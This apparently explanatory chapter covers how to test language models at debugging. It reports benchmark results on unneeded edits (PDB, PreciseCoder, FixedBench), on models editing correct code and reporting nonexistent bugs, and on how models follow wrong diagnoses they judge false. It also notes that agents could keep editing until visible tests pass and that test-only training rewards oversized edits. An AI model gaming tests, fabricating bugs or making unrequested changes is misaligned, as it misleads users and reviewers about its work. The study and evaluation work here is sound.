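These results suggest that a scenario should specify how far the null travels, which files the model is given, what the program should do with absent values, and which tests to hold back.

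**Distance.** The tester can move the lookup further from the crash while keeping the same misspelling and request:

| Where the lookup happens | What the stack trace shows |
|---|---|
| In the loop in `total`, as `int price = catalogue.get(name)` | The line with the lookup |
| In `main`, before it calls `total` | `main`, but at the line that calls `total` |
| In `findPrices`, which returns before `total` starts | Nothing about the lookup |
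| At startup, in a list the program uses much later | Nothing about the lookup, and no recent call to it |

If a model does well on the first version but badly on the third when given all the code, it probably has trouble tracing a null value from one function to another. Testing only the first version would not reveal this problem.

The model can't find the misspelling if it sees only `total` and the stack trace. In that case, its best answer is to say that the null came from whatever code built the list and ask to see that code. The tester should therefore judge this version of the test by a different rule or leave it out of the comparison.

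Showing the model exactly the right files also makes the task easier, but users often can't do this. When Huang and colleagues told the agent using Gemini 3 Pro which files the developers had changed, the share of repairs that matched the developers' rose from 15.3% to 17.2%. The share of crashes it stopped fell from 75.0% to 69.4%, perhaps because it suppressed fewer crashes.

The request should include how to handle missing values, just as a request about a logic error should include the intended behaviour. For example, "Leave items without a price out of both the total and the average" is enough to rule out counting them as 0.

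**Held-out tests** are tests that the model never sees. They matter most for agents, which could otherwise keep editing until the visible tests pass. For the policy above and a limit of 5, with a free sample added to the catalogue at a price of 0, a small set could be:

| Order | Total | Average | What it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea, jam, rice | 7 | 3.5 | Damage to the normal case |
| tea, jam, rcie | 4 | 4 | Counting a missing price as 0 |
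| tea, soap | 4 | 4 | A repair written only for "rcie" |
| tea, free sample | 4 | 2 | Treating a real price of 0 as missing |

In the second and fourth rows, the total is 4 with or without the mistake, so only a test of the average catches it. In the third row, a repair written only for "rcie" still crashes on "soap", so a test of the total alone would catch the mistake.

These tests check the program but can't show whether the model found the misspelling. To assess that, a grader needs a rubric with separate marks for the line that crashed, the lookup that returned null and the misspelled name. Wang and colleagues had their reviewers work out the cause of each bug before judging the repairs. Graders should do the same, so that a plausible repair doesn't influence their diagnosis.

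## Unneeded edits and bugs reported in correct code

Unit tests check only the program that a model returns. Suppose the function `total` has `<` where it needs `<=`, and the request describes it as adding up the prices that do not exceed the limit. A model can write the whole function from that description and pass every test without finding the wrong operator. It gets the same score as a model that found the bug and added the missing `=`.

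Tests are even less informative when the original code was correct. A model may report a bug that doesn't exist and "repair" it, and the program will still pass if the change breaks nothing the tests cover. A tester has to look at what the model changed to catch unneeded edits and false bug reports.

### Scoring the edit as well as the program

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (PDB) does this with injected bugs, so the lines that need repair are known in advance. The researchers started from correct Python solutions in BigCodeBench, whose tasks rely heavily on software libraries, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. They built the main test in four steps:

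1. Have a language model put a bug into a correct solution by inserting, deleting or rewriting one line.
2. Run the unit tests, and keep the faulty program only if it fails.
3. Combine up to four of these bugs in one program, at least three lines apart, so that repairing one should not affect the repair of another.
4. Remove the programs that at least seven of nine models repaired perfectly. This left 5,751 of 7,589.

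A model that repairs three bugs out of four fails the unit tests, just like a model that repairs none. The benchmark therefore checks the bugs one at a time. For each bug, the scoring software keeps the model's change, puts in the correct repair for all the other bugs, and runs the tests. If they pass, the model gets credit for that bug. With k bugs, the two scores are

edit precision = (f₁n₁ + f₂n₂ + … + fₖnₖ) / N

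bug recall = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ) / k

For each bug, f is 1 if the model's repair works and 0 if it doesn't, and n is the number of lines in the reference repair. N is the number of lines the model changed in the whole program.

For example, suppose `total` has two bugs: it starts with `s = 1`, and the loop contains `s -= price`. A model corrects only the starting value. The program still fails its tests, but bug recall is 1/2 and edit precision is 1/1, because the one line the model changed needed changing.

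The opposite case is a repair that works but changes too much. Here the only bug was `<` in place of `<=`:

```python
def total(prices, limit):
    if prices is None:
        return 0
    if not isinstance(limit, (int, float)):
        raise TypeError("limit must be a number")
    s = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price is None:
            continue
        if price < 0:
            raise ValueError("negative price")
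        if price <= limit:
            s += price
    return round(s, 2)
```

The model added eight lines and altered two, but only the line with `<=` needed to change. The program passes its tests and bug recall is 1/1, but edit precision is 1/10. Some of the other nine changes could do harm. A price that is `None` because of a misspelled name now disappears without an error, and a shop that records refunds as negative prices can no longer use the function.

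The published scores are slightly more lenient than the formula. If the model's repair needs more lines than the reference repair, the main test allows up to two extra lines per bug. That allowance doesn't apply here, because the tests pass with only the one corrected line.

Experienced Python programmers rated how well targeted a sample of repairs was, and their ratings agreed fairly well with edit precision (a rank correlation of 0.72). But the scoring marks down some good repairs. Of the inspected repairs that passed the tests with imperfect scores, 16.5% had lost marks on recall. Most of these were working repairs that the software had failed to match to the bug, often because the model had restructured the code around it.

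### High pass rates with low precision

Every model was prompted to make minimal edits. PDB-Wild, in the lower part of the table, is a smaller test with bugs that span several lines. Some of these bugs are in project files more than a thousand lines long.

| Test | Model | Edit precision | Bug recall | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line bugs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.4% | 75.7% |
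| One-line bugs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 83.5% | 78.1% |
| One-line bugs | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 65.8% | 77.2% | 70.3% |
| One-line bugs | DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 45.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| One-line bugs | GPT-5.1-Codex | 39.7% | 71.7% | 76.1% |
| PDB-Wild | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 85.6% | 85.1% |
| PDB-Wild | Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.8% | 83.4% | 75.8% |
| PDB-Wild | GPT-5.5 | 60.9% | 83.0% | 84.3% |

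On one-line bugs, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning has the highest pass rate of all nine models and the second-lowest precision. GPT-5.1-Codex passes more often than Qwen3-Coder, but well over half of the lines it changes are unnecessary, compared with about a third of Qwen3-Coder's. Ranking the models by pass rate would put them in nearly the wrong order for someone who has to review every changed line.

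The same thing happens with newer models. GPT-5.5 passes 8.5 points more often than Claude Opus 4.7 on PDB-Wild, with precision 17 points lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro does well on both, so a high pass rate doesn't require large edits. (Claude Opus 4.7 also wrote some of the PDB-Wild bugs, which could have made them easier or harder for it.)

Letting a model try again doesn't improve precision much. The researchers allowed up to three more attempts on 500 of the programs, and in one version they showed the model the unit tests and error messages. Pass rates and bug recall rose, while precision mostly stayed the same or fell. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the best precision of the agents, at only about 50%. Retries may not help precision because the model treats a failed test as a reason to change more code, and the feedback doesn't show which edits were unnecessary.

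Much of the precision that models do have comes from the instruction to make minimal edits. When the researchers removed it, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points and GPT-5.1-Codex's was below 20%. Two testers who worded the request differently could therefore get very different precision scores for the same model.

Unneeded edits can also make an otherwise correct repair fail. In 39% of the answers that failed the tests despite containing some correct edits, the model had fixed every injected bug but broken something else.

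### What training on test results teaches

Developers often train coding models by reinforcement learning from unit tests. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and training makes the attempts that passed more likely. A ten-line repair earns the same reward as a one-line repair if both pass the tests.

In *PreciseCoder* (October 2026), Zhan, Chai and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on PDB programs and rewarded it only for passing the tests. During training, the average repair grew from 3.9 changed lines to 8.3. They also tested the model on 200 correct programs at intervals. It left 30.8% of them unchanged at the start and about 20.5% by the end, although it had never seen a correct program in training.

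Their alternative, PreciseCoder, adds the two PDB scores to the reward:

reward = ⅔ × (1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0) + ⅓ × F₁

F₁ is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For the ten-line repair of `total`, it is 2 × 0.1 × 1 / 1.1, or about 0.18, so the reward is about 0.73. A one-line repair gets the full 1. (The training procedure rescales both parts before adding them, so the model learns from somewhat different numbers.)

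The researchers found that the length of an edit is a poor predictor of whether it works. They also tested the simpler remedy of penalising long edits, and the 4B and 9B models they trained this way had slightly lower pass rates than the ones they trained with PreciseCoder.

The next table compares the methods on 1,205 faulty programs and 1,512 correct ones that the models had not trained on. It also includes GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning, which the researchers tested without further training:

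| Model | Pass rate | Edit precision | Lines changed | Correct programs left alone | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 36.5% | 35.8% | 15.3 | 30.6% | 19.3% |
| Trained on tests alone | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| Trained with PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 | 48.0% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 72.9% | 49.8% | 7.4 | 31.1% | 15.5% |
| Trained on tests alone | 76.3% | 43.2% | 7.9 | 26.9% | 12.6% |
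| Trained with PreciseCoder | 79.3% | 79.2% | 2.6 | 45.8% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.1% | 61.5% | 4.1 | 48.0% | 9.3% |

Training on tests alone lowered precision and led both models to edit correct code more often, and the same happened with a third model with 9 billion parameters. The evidence that this training makes edits longer is more mixed. On these new programs, the 4B and 9B models changed slightly fewer lines after training, so edits grew longer mainly on the training programs. All three models broke fewer correct programs after training, even though they edited more of them.

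Models that edit faulty code more precisely also seem to leave correct code alone more often. PreciseCoder never shows the model a correct program, yet it raised the share of correct programs left alone by 15 to 17 points. In a separate experiment, Zhan and colleagues added correct programs to test-only training. The 4B model then left 73.7% of correct programs alone, and its precision on faulty ones rose from 30.0% to 53.9%. But its pass rate fell from 55.1% to 50.6%, so some of the restraint came at the expense of real repairs.

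### GPT-5.6 Sol on correct programs

GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 86.1% of the faulty programs, more than any other model in the comparison, but nearly two in five of the lines it changed did not need changing. It also edited 52% of the correct programs. These edits caused 9.3% of all the correct programs to fail their tests, or about 18% of those it edited.

These figures come from a prompt that told the models to fix the bugs and labelled every program "Buggy code", so a model had to contradict the user to leave a correct program alone. This is a fair test, since users do misdiagnose their own programs, but it doesn't measure how often a model reports nonexistent bugs when asked a neutral question.

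Zhan and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to check for bugs first and return the code unchanged if there were none. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still edited about a quarter of the correct programs with this prompt, but the share it left unchanged rose from 39.7% to 74.0%, and the share it broke fell from 21.5% to 10.0%. They didn't include GPT-5.6 Sol in this comparison, but it would probably improve too, since all the models they tried did.

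A model may leave a program unchanged without having judged it correct. The 9B PreciseCoder model used up its reasoning allowance on 99% of the correct programs. On the few where it finished early, it left the code unchanged only 14% of the time, and it usually made edits because it had wrongly identified a bug. It may therefore have left some of the other programs unchanged only because it reached the limit before identifying one. A tester can check this by asking the model to say whether the program is correct when it returns the code.

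GPT-5.6 Sol can edit more precisely than it does by default. When the researchers added the 9B model's written reasoning to the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol's precision rose from 61.5% to 66.1% and its pass rate rose by about one percentage point. The reasoning probably helped by identifying the suspect line and assessing whether each change was worth making, since the smaller model is unlikely to have improved GPT-5.6 Sol's programming ability.

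### Issues that someone has already fixed

Agents meet the same problem when a bug report is out of date. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) introduces FixedBench, a benchmark for this situation. Each of its 200 tasks gives an agent a problem report from SWE-bench Verified and a project in which the developers' fix has already been applied. The right response is to leave the program as it is, though agents can add tests, comments or documentation without losing marks.

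The five models made unneeded changes to the code in 35% to 65% of cases, even though the software was ready to run and the fix was the most recent entry in the project's change history.

The researchers then varied the instruction for two of the models. The table shows how often each one correctly left the code alone:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
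| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the problem, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the problem, then fix it or, if it is gone, say so and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agent to reproduce the problem first did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini perform worse. That instruction still ended by telling the agent to fix something. According to a model that classified Claude's recorded actions, Claude recognised that the bug was already fixed about as often under the third instruction (79.5%) as under the fourth (81.0%), but it edited the code more often when the instruction did not say that changing nothing was acceptable. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning setting from low to extra high made no significant difference.

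The fourth instruction looks like an easy remedy, and it didn't reduce success on ordinary reports of unfixed bugs. But it made the opposite error more common. Gloaguen and colleagues set up 150 cases in which a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, had tried to fix the problem and failed, so the code still needed work:

| Instruction | Model | Wrongly left the code alone | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
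| The report alone | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.7% | 8.7% |
| The report alone | GPT-5.4 mini | 77.3% | 5.3% |
| Fix it or change nothing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.3% | 6.0% |
| Fix it or change nothing | GPT-5.4 mini | 93.6% | 2.9% |

With the report alone, Claude left the code untouched in 65.0% of cases when the fix was right and in 70.7% when it was wrong, so it seems to have barely distinguished right fixes from wrong ones. The two sets of problems differ, and the ones GPT-5 nano failed on are harder, but the failed fixes clearly made Claude do worse. Without them, it solved 27.3% of the same problems, about three times as many as with them.

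So a high abstention score on correct code can come from good judgment or from a general reluctance to edit. A set of scenarios needs a third version of each program, with a repair that looks complete but isn't. For `total`, the repair for the complaint "a price equal to the limit goes missing" could be to add `or price == 5` to the condition. That works only when the limit is 5, so a model that runs only the user's example won't detect the remaining bug.

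### Earlier studies of student code

False diagnoses have long been a problem in programming help for beginners. The two studies here used models that are now well out of date, so their results are historical.

Hellas, Koutcheme and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests*, took 150 requests for help from an online course in the language Dart. GPT-3.5 identified at least one real problem in 82% of the programs and all the problems in 55%. It also reported problems that didn't exist in 72 of the 150 cases, or 48%. (The paper's summary gives 40%, which comes from a smaller comparison of 30 requests.)

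One student's loop for printing a list backwards started one position past the end. GPT-3.5's answer explained this correctly, but also included advice to remove an extra closing brace. There was no extra brace, and removing one would have caused the syntax error that the advice was meant to prevent. As with Codex's explanations of error messages, readers couldn't have detected the mistake from the tone, since fewer than ten of the 150 answers sounded at all unsure.

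Every program in that study had at least one fault, so it can't show how GPT-3.5 would have responded to correct code. *Assessing Large Language Models for Automated Feedback Generation* (Silva and Costa, 2025) included 19 correct programs among its 45 student solutions. GPT-4o-mini marked 7 of the 19 as wrong, GPT-4o marked 5 and GPT-4-Turbo marked 4. In several cases, the feedback reported a formatting error in output that was formatted correctly.

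The researchers graded 190 hints that four models wrote for solutions they had correctly judged to be wrong. They found some flaw in 37% of the hints, and 23 hints (12%) described an error that wasn't there. With five students and five assignments, the exact rates don't mean much.

GPT-4-Turbo misjudged 21% of the correct solutions, and GPT-5.6 Sol edited 52% of the correct programs in its test, but the tests differed too much to show that models have got worse. Silva and Costa asked whether the code was correct, while GPT-5.6 Sol was told that the code was buggy. FixedBench shows how much such a difference in the prompt can matter. The programs also differed, and nobody seems to have run the old and new models on the same correct programs with the same request.

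### When a larger edit is an improvement

A developer might object that the nine extra changes to `total` are good practice, because real input is messy and someone who asks for help with one bug may welcome protection against the next. On this view, a model gets a lower edit precision score for being thorough.

The best evidence on unneeded edits comes from *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026). The study injected small bugs into 400 BigCodeBench solutions, asked models to repair them, and measured how much more each model changed than the repair needed. In one case, only one line needed correcting, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks, type conversions and a procedure for resampling a curve. The one-line repair passed the same five tests as GPT-5.4's version.

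They then classified 530 repairs that passed the tests but changed far more than necessary. A repair could fall into more than one category:

| What the extra changes did | Share of large repairs | What it might look like in `total` |
|---|---|---|
| Added checks or fallbacks | 64% | Reject negative prices |
| Solved the task again in a different way | 63% | Replace the loop with a call to `sum` |
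| Changed outputs or side effects | 35% | Round the result |
| Added features such as plots or reports | 24% | Print how many prices it skipped |

The third row is the hardest to defend as an improvement. Other parts of a program may depend on the exact output, and the person who asked for a repair may not notice the change.

In an audit of 100 large repairs, Zhu and colleagues judged that 82.3% of those they could classify contained unnecessary edits and that the rest were valid alternative fixes. One person did the audit, so the exact share is uncertain. The objection is therefore right in perhaps one case in six, though mostly for a different reason, which is that the model had found a good repair that the reference didn't cover.

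The extra changes didn't make the repairs more reliable either. When the researchers added a request to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess fell by a third and the pass rate rose by 2.3 points. This suggests that models can make smaller edits without giving up correct repairs, though the extra changes may have benefits that the tests don't cover, such as better handling of bad input.

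A small edit can still be a bad one. For example, skipping every `None` price in the shop program takes only two lines, and it could get full marks for precision if the only test checks that the program no longer crashes.

A scenario should allow a larger edit in these cases:

- The user asks for more than a repair, as in "Fix this and make it safe for bad input". Zhu and colleagues leave redesigns and new features out of their test for the same reason.
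- More than one repair is valid. The judging rule should then accept any of them and count only the changes that none of them needs.
- The same mistake occurs in several places, or the cause lies in another function. The reference repair should be as large as the real one.
- The program has a second, real bug that the tester missed. This explained 1.9% of the imprecise repairs that the PDB researchers inspected.

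For an ordinary request such as "Fix the bug", a grader can reward thoroughness without rewarding unrequested changes by giving credit for true warnings and deducting it for false ones. For example, the model can correct `<` to `<=`, warn that `total` will crash on a missing price, and offer to handle that too. The user then decides what a missing price should mean.

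## Where the same model's help is inconsistent

In the FixedBench experiment, a change of instruction more than doubled how often GPT-5.4 mini correctly left already repaired code alone. Someone who had tried only the better wording would expect much better help than the other one gives. A tester can look for inconsistency of this kind with four comparisons:

| What changes | What stays the same | Example with `total` |
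|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Ask five times what `total([4, 9, 3], 5)` returns |
| The wording or a small detail | The sub-task | Ask again with a limit of 6, or in other words |
| The sub-task | The program | Ask what the `TypeError` means, then why a price is `None` |
| The surrounding information | The program and the sub-task | Add a wrong diagnosis or an old traceback |

Repeated runs come first because they are the baseline for every other comparison. If a model's answers vary when nothing changes, some of the variation after a change in wording would have happened anyway.

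### Repeated runs

Here are three models that each succeed 90% of the time on average:

| How the 90% comes about | Items the model gets right five times in a row | Items on which two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeds 90% of the time on every item | 59% | 18% |
| It always succeeds on half the items and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest | 66% | 16% |
| It always succeeds on 90% of the items and never on the rest | 90% | 0% |

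The first figure is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.59. In general, if the model succeeds on item i with probability pᵢ, the share of n items that it should get right k times in a row is

(p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + pₙᵏ) / n

For the second model this is (1 + 0.8⁵) / 2, or 0.66.

The tester doesn't know these probabilities and has to estimate the result from a limited number of runs. Suppose a model succeeds on an item in four runs out of five, and the tester wants to estimate the chance of two successes in a row. Five runs make ten possible pairs, and both runs succeed in six of them, so the estimate is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% gives 64%, but this method gives slightly too high an estimate on average.

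A consistent model can still be wrong. The third model is perfectly consistent, but it is wrong every time on a tenth of the items, so asking again about those never helps. Five attempts with the first model almost always include a correct answer. The first model is therefore better for someone who can check the answers, but worse for a beginner who asks once and believes the answer.

Azaiz, Kiesler and Strickroth (2024), in *Feedback-Generation for Programming Exercises With GPT-4*, repeated each of their requests three times. They took 55 Java programs by first-year students in Munich and asked GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, to find all the errors and give hints for correcting them. Feedback counted as completely correct only if it dealt with every problem and following it would produce a correct program:

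| Exercise | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print odd numbers with a loop (33 programs) | 21 | 19 | 18 |
| Build a queue from a linked list (22 programs) | 11 | 8 | 9 |

The totals look fairly steady, but they don't show whether the same students got good feedback each time. The totals would be the same if 26 of the 55 programs got completely correct feedback in all three runs or if none did. Readers can tell which happened only if the tester publishes the results for each program.

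Other parts of the feedback varied more. On the loop exercise, GPT-4 Turbo suggested improvements to how the program worked in 19 answers in the first run, 10 in the second and 5 in the third. Chance alone would rarely produce a spread this wide. The model's behaviour may have changed between runs, or the researchers may have been stricter about what counted as an improvement in some answers than in others.

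A single answer can also contradict itself. Azaiz and colleagues found contradictions in 37 of the 165 answers, such as feedback that called a program correct and then listed an error to fix.

### Near-identical requests

A question neighbourhood is a set of nearly identical questions that a tester generates from one template. For `total`, the template could be "What does `total([4, 9, 3], limit)` return?", with every limit from 2 to 10. Running the function supplies the answers:

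| Limit | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 16 | 16 |
| Answer from a model that reads `<=` as `<` | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 16 |

A model with this misreading scores six out of nine, and its three errors all occur where the limit equals one of the prices. That pattern identifies the fault much better than the score does. A model that also scored six out of nine but missed different limits each time would probably be making careless mistakes rather than misreading the code.

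The CoRE test includes different programs for the same problem. GPT-5 made no errors on 84.6% of the problems. Given its average score of 95.4%, it would have been error-free on only about 21% of them if its errors had been scattered at random, so the errors must have clustered in a few problems. A user with one of those problems would keep getting poor answers, while other users would hardly notice a weakness.

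Testing whether rewording a request affects the results needs the same care. If a model succeeds 90% of the time on every item under either wording, its results under the two wordings will differ on 18% of the items, as they would between two runs of the same wording. If the tester finds a difference on 25%, only about 7 percentage points of that are evidence that the wording matters. A tester who runs each wording only once cannot separate the effect of wording from the variation between runs.

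### Different sub-tasks on one program

Liu and colleagues tested ten models on *RepoDebug*, asking in each request whether the file contained an error, which of 22 types it was, which line it was on, and what that line should be. The sub-tasks can therefore be compared within a single answer.

Some answers contained a correct repair but a wrong diagnosis. In one Rust file, line 270 had `==` in place of `=`. GPT-4o wrote the correct line, `let mut result = None;`, but placed the error on line 485 and picked the opposite error type, `=` in place of `==`. The researchers saw this pattern repeatedly and concluded that the models were better at writing plausible repairs than at locating errors.

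Their repair score can't show how often it happened, though, because it credits only repairs on lines that the model located correctly. GPT-4o's repair of the Rust file would have scored zero. The repair would have failed in an editor that applied changes by line number, but a person reading the answer could have used it.

The scores for syntax errors show how large the gaps between sub-tasks can be:

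| Model | Named the type | Found the line | Repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.2% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.2% | 5.9% | 4.7% |

Both models named the type far more often than they found the line, perhaps only because it is harder to find and count lines in a long file. But the difficulty of the sub-tasks can't explain why the two models change places. DeepSeek R1 was better at naming errors and only about half as good at locating them, on the same files. When two models rank differently on two sub-tasks, at least one of them must have a particular strength or weakness. (Both models are well out of date, so the percentages themselves say little about current ones.)

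Even that comparison leaves out something a tester should report. Suppose a model explains 80 of 100 faults correctly and repairs 80 of the 100 programs. These might be the same 80 programs, or only 60 might have both a correct explanation and a correct repair:

| | Repair works | Repair fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation correct** | 60 | 20 |
| **Explanation wrong** | 20 | 0 |

In the second case, a learner gets a working program with a false explanation one time in five, which the two scores of 80% do not show.

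### One bug at a time, or several together

A model may also repair a bug when it is the only one but fail when there is another nearby. In *CODEWALK*, Fang and colleagues tested this with real bugs from 270 software projects. They grouped bugs that had existed in a project at the same time, where the developers' fix for each bug shared at least one changed file with another fix in the group. An agent received the project and the names of the failing tests, and had to make all the tests pass. It was told that there were several bugs but not how many.

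In one task, both bugs were in the same function of python-tabulate, a tool for printing tables. One shifted the column headers when the user hid a named index, and the other added headers to an empty table.

| Model | One bug | Two bugs | Three bugs | Three bugs, if each repair succeeded independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 86.5% | 78.6% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 82.0% | 61.5% | 43.5% | 55.1% |
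| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.5% | 17.5% | 6.5% | 8.2% |

The last column is the single-bug rate cubed. It comes close to the observed rate for Qwen3.5-9B, so that model mostly failed because it couldn't repair the individual bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired all 200 single bugs but failed on more than a fifth of the groups of three.

Bad luck is unlikely to explain GPT-5.6 Sol's results. It succeeded on single bugs 200 times out of 200. Its true failure rate on them could still be as high as about 1.5%, but even then, three such bugs together would cause a failure only about 4% of the time.

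Fang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra failures. The agent has to work out several causes from one mixed list of failing tests, and a repair for one bug can disturb the code around another. They also report that for GPT-5.6 Sol, 100% of the failures they could check were "interference errors", meaning that the model had solved every bug in the group separately. That figure adds no information, because a model that solves every single-bug task can't fail in any other way. Some failures may also have come from the limit on how long an agent could work, since a run that used up its budget counted as a failure and three repairs take longer than one.

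Two bugs can even hide each other. Suppose `total` starts with `s = 5` instead of 0 and also has `<` instead of `<=`. `total([4, 5], 5)` then returns 9, which is correct, because the extra 5 at the start replaces the price that the condition wrongly leaves out. If a model repairs only the condition, the result becomes 14, a test that used to pass fails, and the model may undo its correct repair. To check whether a model can handle this, a tester needs a scenario with both bugs as well as one for each bug alone.

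### A wrong diagnosis in the request

People who ask for help often say what they think is wrong. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, measured what happens when that diagnosis is wrong. Five models tried to repair 538 faulty Python programs for algorithm problems, each with a description and tests. They tried every program once with a correct diagnosis, once with a wrong one and once with none. The wrong diagnosis confidently blamed a real part of the program that wasn't the cause, and told the model what to change there.

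The table shows how many of the 538 programs each model repaired:

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | Repaired only with the correct one | Repaired only with the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 518 (96%) | 459 (85%) | 68 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 485 (90%) | 323 (60%) | 175 | 13 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 484 (90%) | 353 (66%) | 147 | 16 |
| GLM-5 | 466 (87%) | 302 (56%) | 187 | 23 |
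| Qwen3-Coder | 397 (74%) | 313 (58%) | 118 | 34 |

These differences are clearly significant under McNemar's test for all five models. When given a correct diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 score almost the same, not far below GPT-5.3 Codex, but when given a wrong one, Claude falls 25 points behind GPT-5.3 Codex. Most of that gap would not appear in a benchmark that gave only correct diagnoses.

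But the gap between the first two columns exaggerates the harm of a wrong diagnosis, because a correct one helps the model. The fair comparison is with no diagnosis. The three open models (Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder) did worse with a wrong diagnosis than with none. The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did too.

One of the programs walks along a grid. It called a method `to_back`, but the programmer had mistyped the method's name as `to_backt`. The wrong diagnosis was that the code for turning right was faulty. Qwen3-Coder changed that code but did not fix the misspelling, and its program passed 5 of 99 tests. With no diagnosis, its program passed 30.

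Jaiswal and colleagues also asked the models, in a separate request, whether each wrong diagnosis had identified the real cause. The models overwhelmingly answered that it had not, although they had often followed it when repairing the code. The researchers conclude that models know an instruction is wrong and obey it anyway. A milder reading is that the repair request told the models to act on the diagnosis rather than judge it, so with reasoning off or low they may never have compared it with the code. Either way, a user can benefit from asking the model to check a suspected cause before asking for a repair.

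The paper also reports that more reasoning didn't help, but this is hard to interpret because reasoning and code shared a fixed token limit, and many answers reached it before the model had written any code. A higher limit might have changed the result, as it did for loop tracing.

In a further experiment, the models received a new wrong diagnosis after each of up to five more attempts, then had five chances to repair the damage without further wrong diagnoses. Most of the damaged programs stayed broken. The researchers call the damage irrecoverable if, after those five chances, a program still does no better on the tests than the original faulty one. Models recovered far more often when they started from the original faulty programs, but the two groups contained different problems. A model had already failed repeatedly on the damaged programs, so they were probably harder to begin with.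 A cleaner test would compare repairs starting from the original and damaged versions of the same programs.

### A false idea in the explanation or in the plan

The location of the wrong information in the request also matters. In *Poison Valleys* (Skarich, 2026), each request contained a hypothesis about the bug's cause and a plan for changing the code. The same false idea appeared in either the hypothesis or the plan, while the other part stayed correct.

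The experiment had two repair tasks, which Skarich built on real Python projects. In the first, a program had to claim several items from a queue stored on disk, or none of them if anything went wrong. One false idea was that, after an error, setting each item back to "ready" works as well as undoing the whole operation at once. This idea is a mistaken claim about the software when worded as a hypothesis, and an instruction to write the code that resets the items when worded as a plan. Both methods leave the final state looking right, but if the items are reset one by one, another program using the same queue could briefly see some as claimed when they should have been available. The second task was a shortest-path search in which the starting point determined which roads a route could use.

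| Task | Failures with the false idea in the hypothesis | Failures with the false idea in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | 59 of 270 (21.9%) | 145 of 265 (54.7%) |
| Shortest path | 101 of 189 (53.4%) | 156 of 188 (83.0%) |

The two groups had slightly different mixes of models and false ideas. After adjusting for this, Skarich found that moving the false idea into the plan raised failures by 32 points on the queue and 29 on the shortest path. Once the false idea was in the plan, adding the matching hypothesis made little difference.

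We would expect this if models treat a plan as an instruction and a hypothesis as a suggestion. A correct plan can also make up for a wrong hypothesis, since the model only has to carry out the plan. For `total`, the remark "I think the loop is creating the `None`" would probably do less harm than "Make the loop skip every `None`", which tells the model to write the wrong repair.

The failures also followed a pattern. When the plan contained the idea about resetting queue items, 92% of the 25 resulting programs failed only the checks on what other programs could see. A pass rate alone would not have distinguished these from programs that didn't work at all.

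The effect depended heavily on the model, ranging on the queue from a 4-point fall in failures to a 45-point rise. The experiment included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, so the weakness isn't confined to old models, but two artificial tasks can't show how common it is. Because very few requests had both parts correct, the study is better evidence of where a false idea does the most harm than of how much harm a false hypothesis does on its own.

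### Reports about an earlier version of the code

Information can also be wrong because it is out of date. A programmer might correct a line, forget to rerun the program, and paste the old traceback with the new code. An agent can have the same problem if its software gives it a test report from before the last edit.

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, tested this with 27 short Python tasks. For each task they saved one correct program and one faulty one. They gave the correct program to a model for another revision, along with a report, and counted how often the model broke it. The model could return the code unchanged. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B, with five runs per task:

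| What came with the correct program | Programs the model broke, of 135 |
|---|---|
| A current test report | 4 |
| Only whether the current tests passed | 4 |
| A note that no report was available | 10 |
| Neutral text as long as the outdated report | 17 |
| An outdated report, from the faulty program | 34 |

The model broke 34 programs when given the outdated report, over eight times as many as with the current one. It also broke 17 when given the neutral control text, which contained nothing about the program, so part of the damage came from having extra text in the request or from the lack of confirmation that the code worked. The difference between the outdated report and the neutral text was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. All 34 programs broken with the outdated report came from 12 of the 27 tasks.

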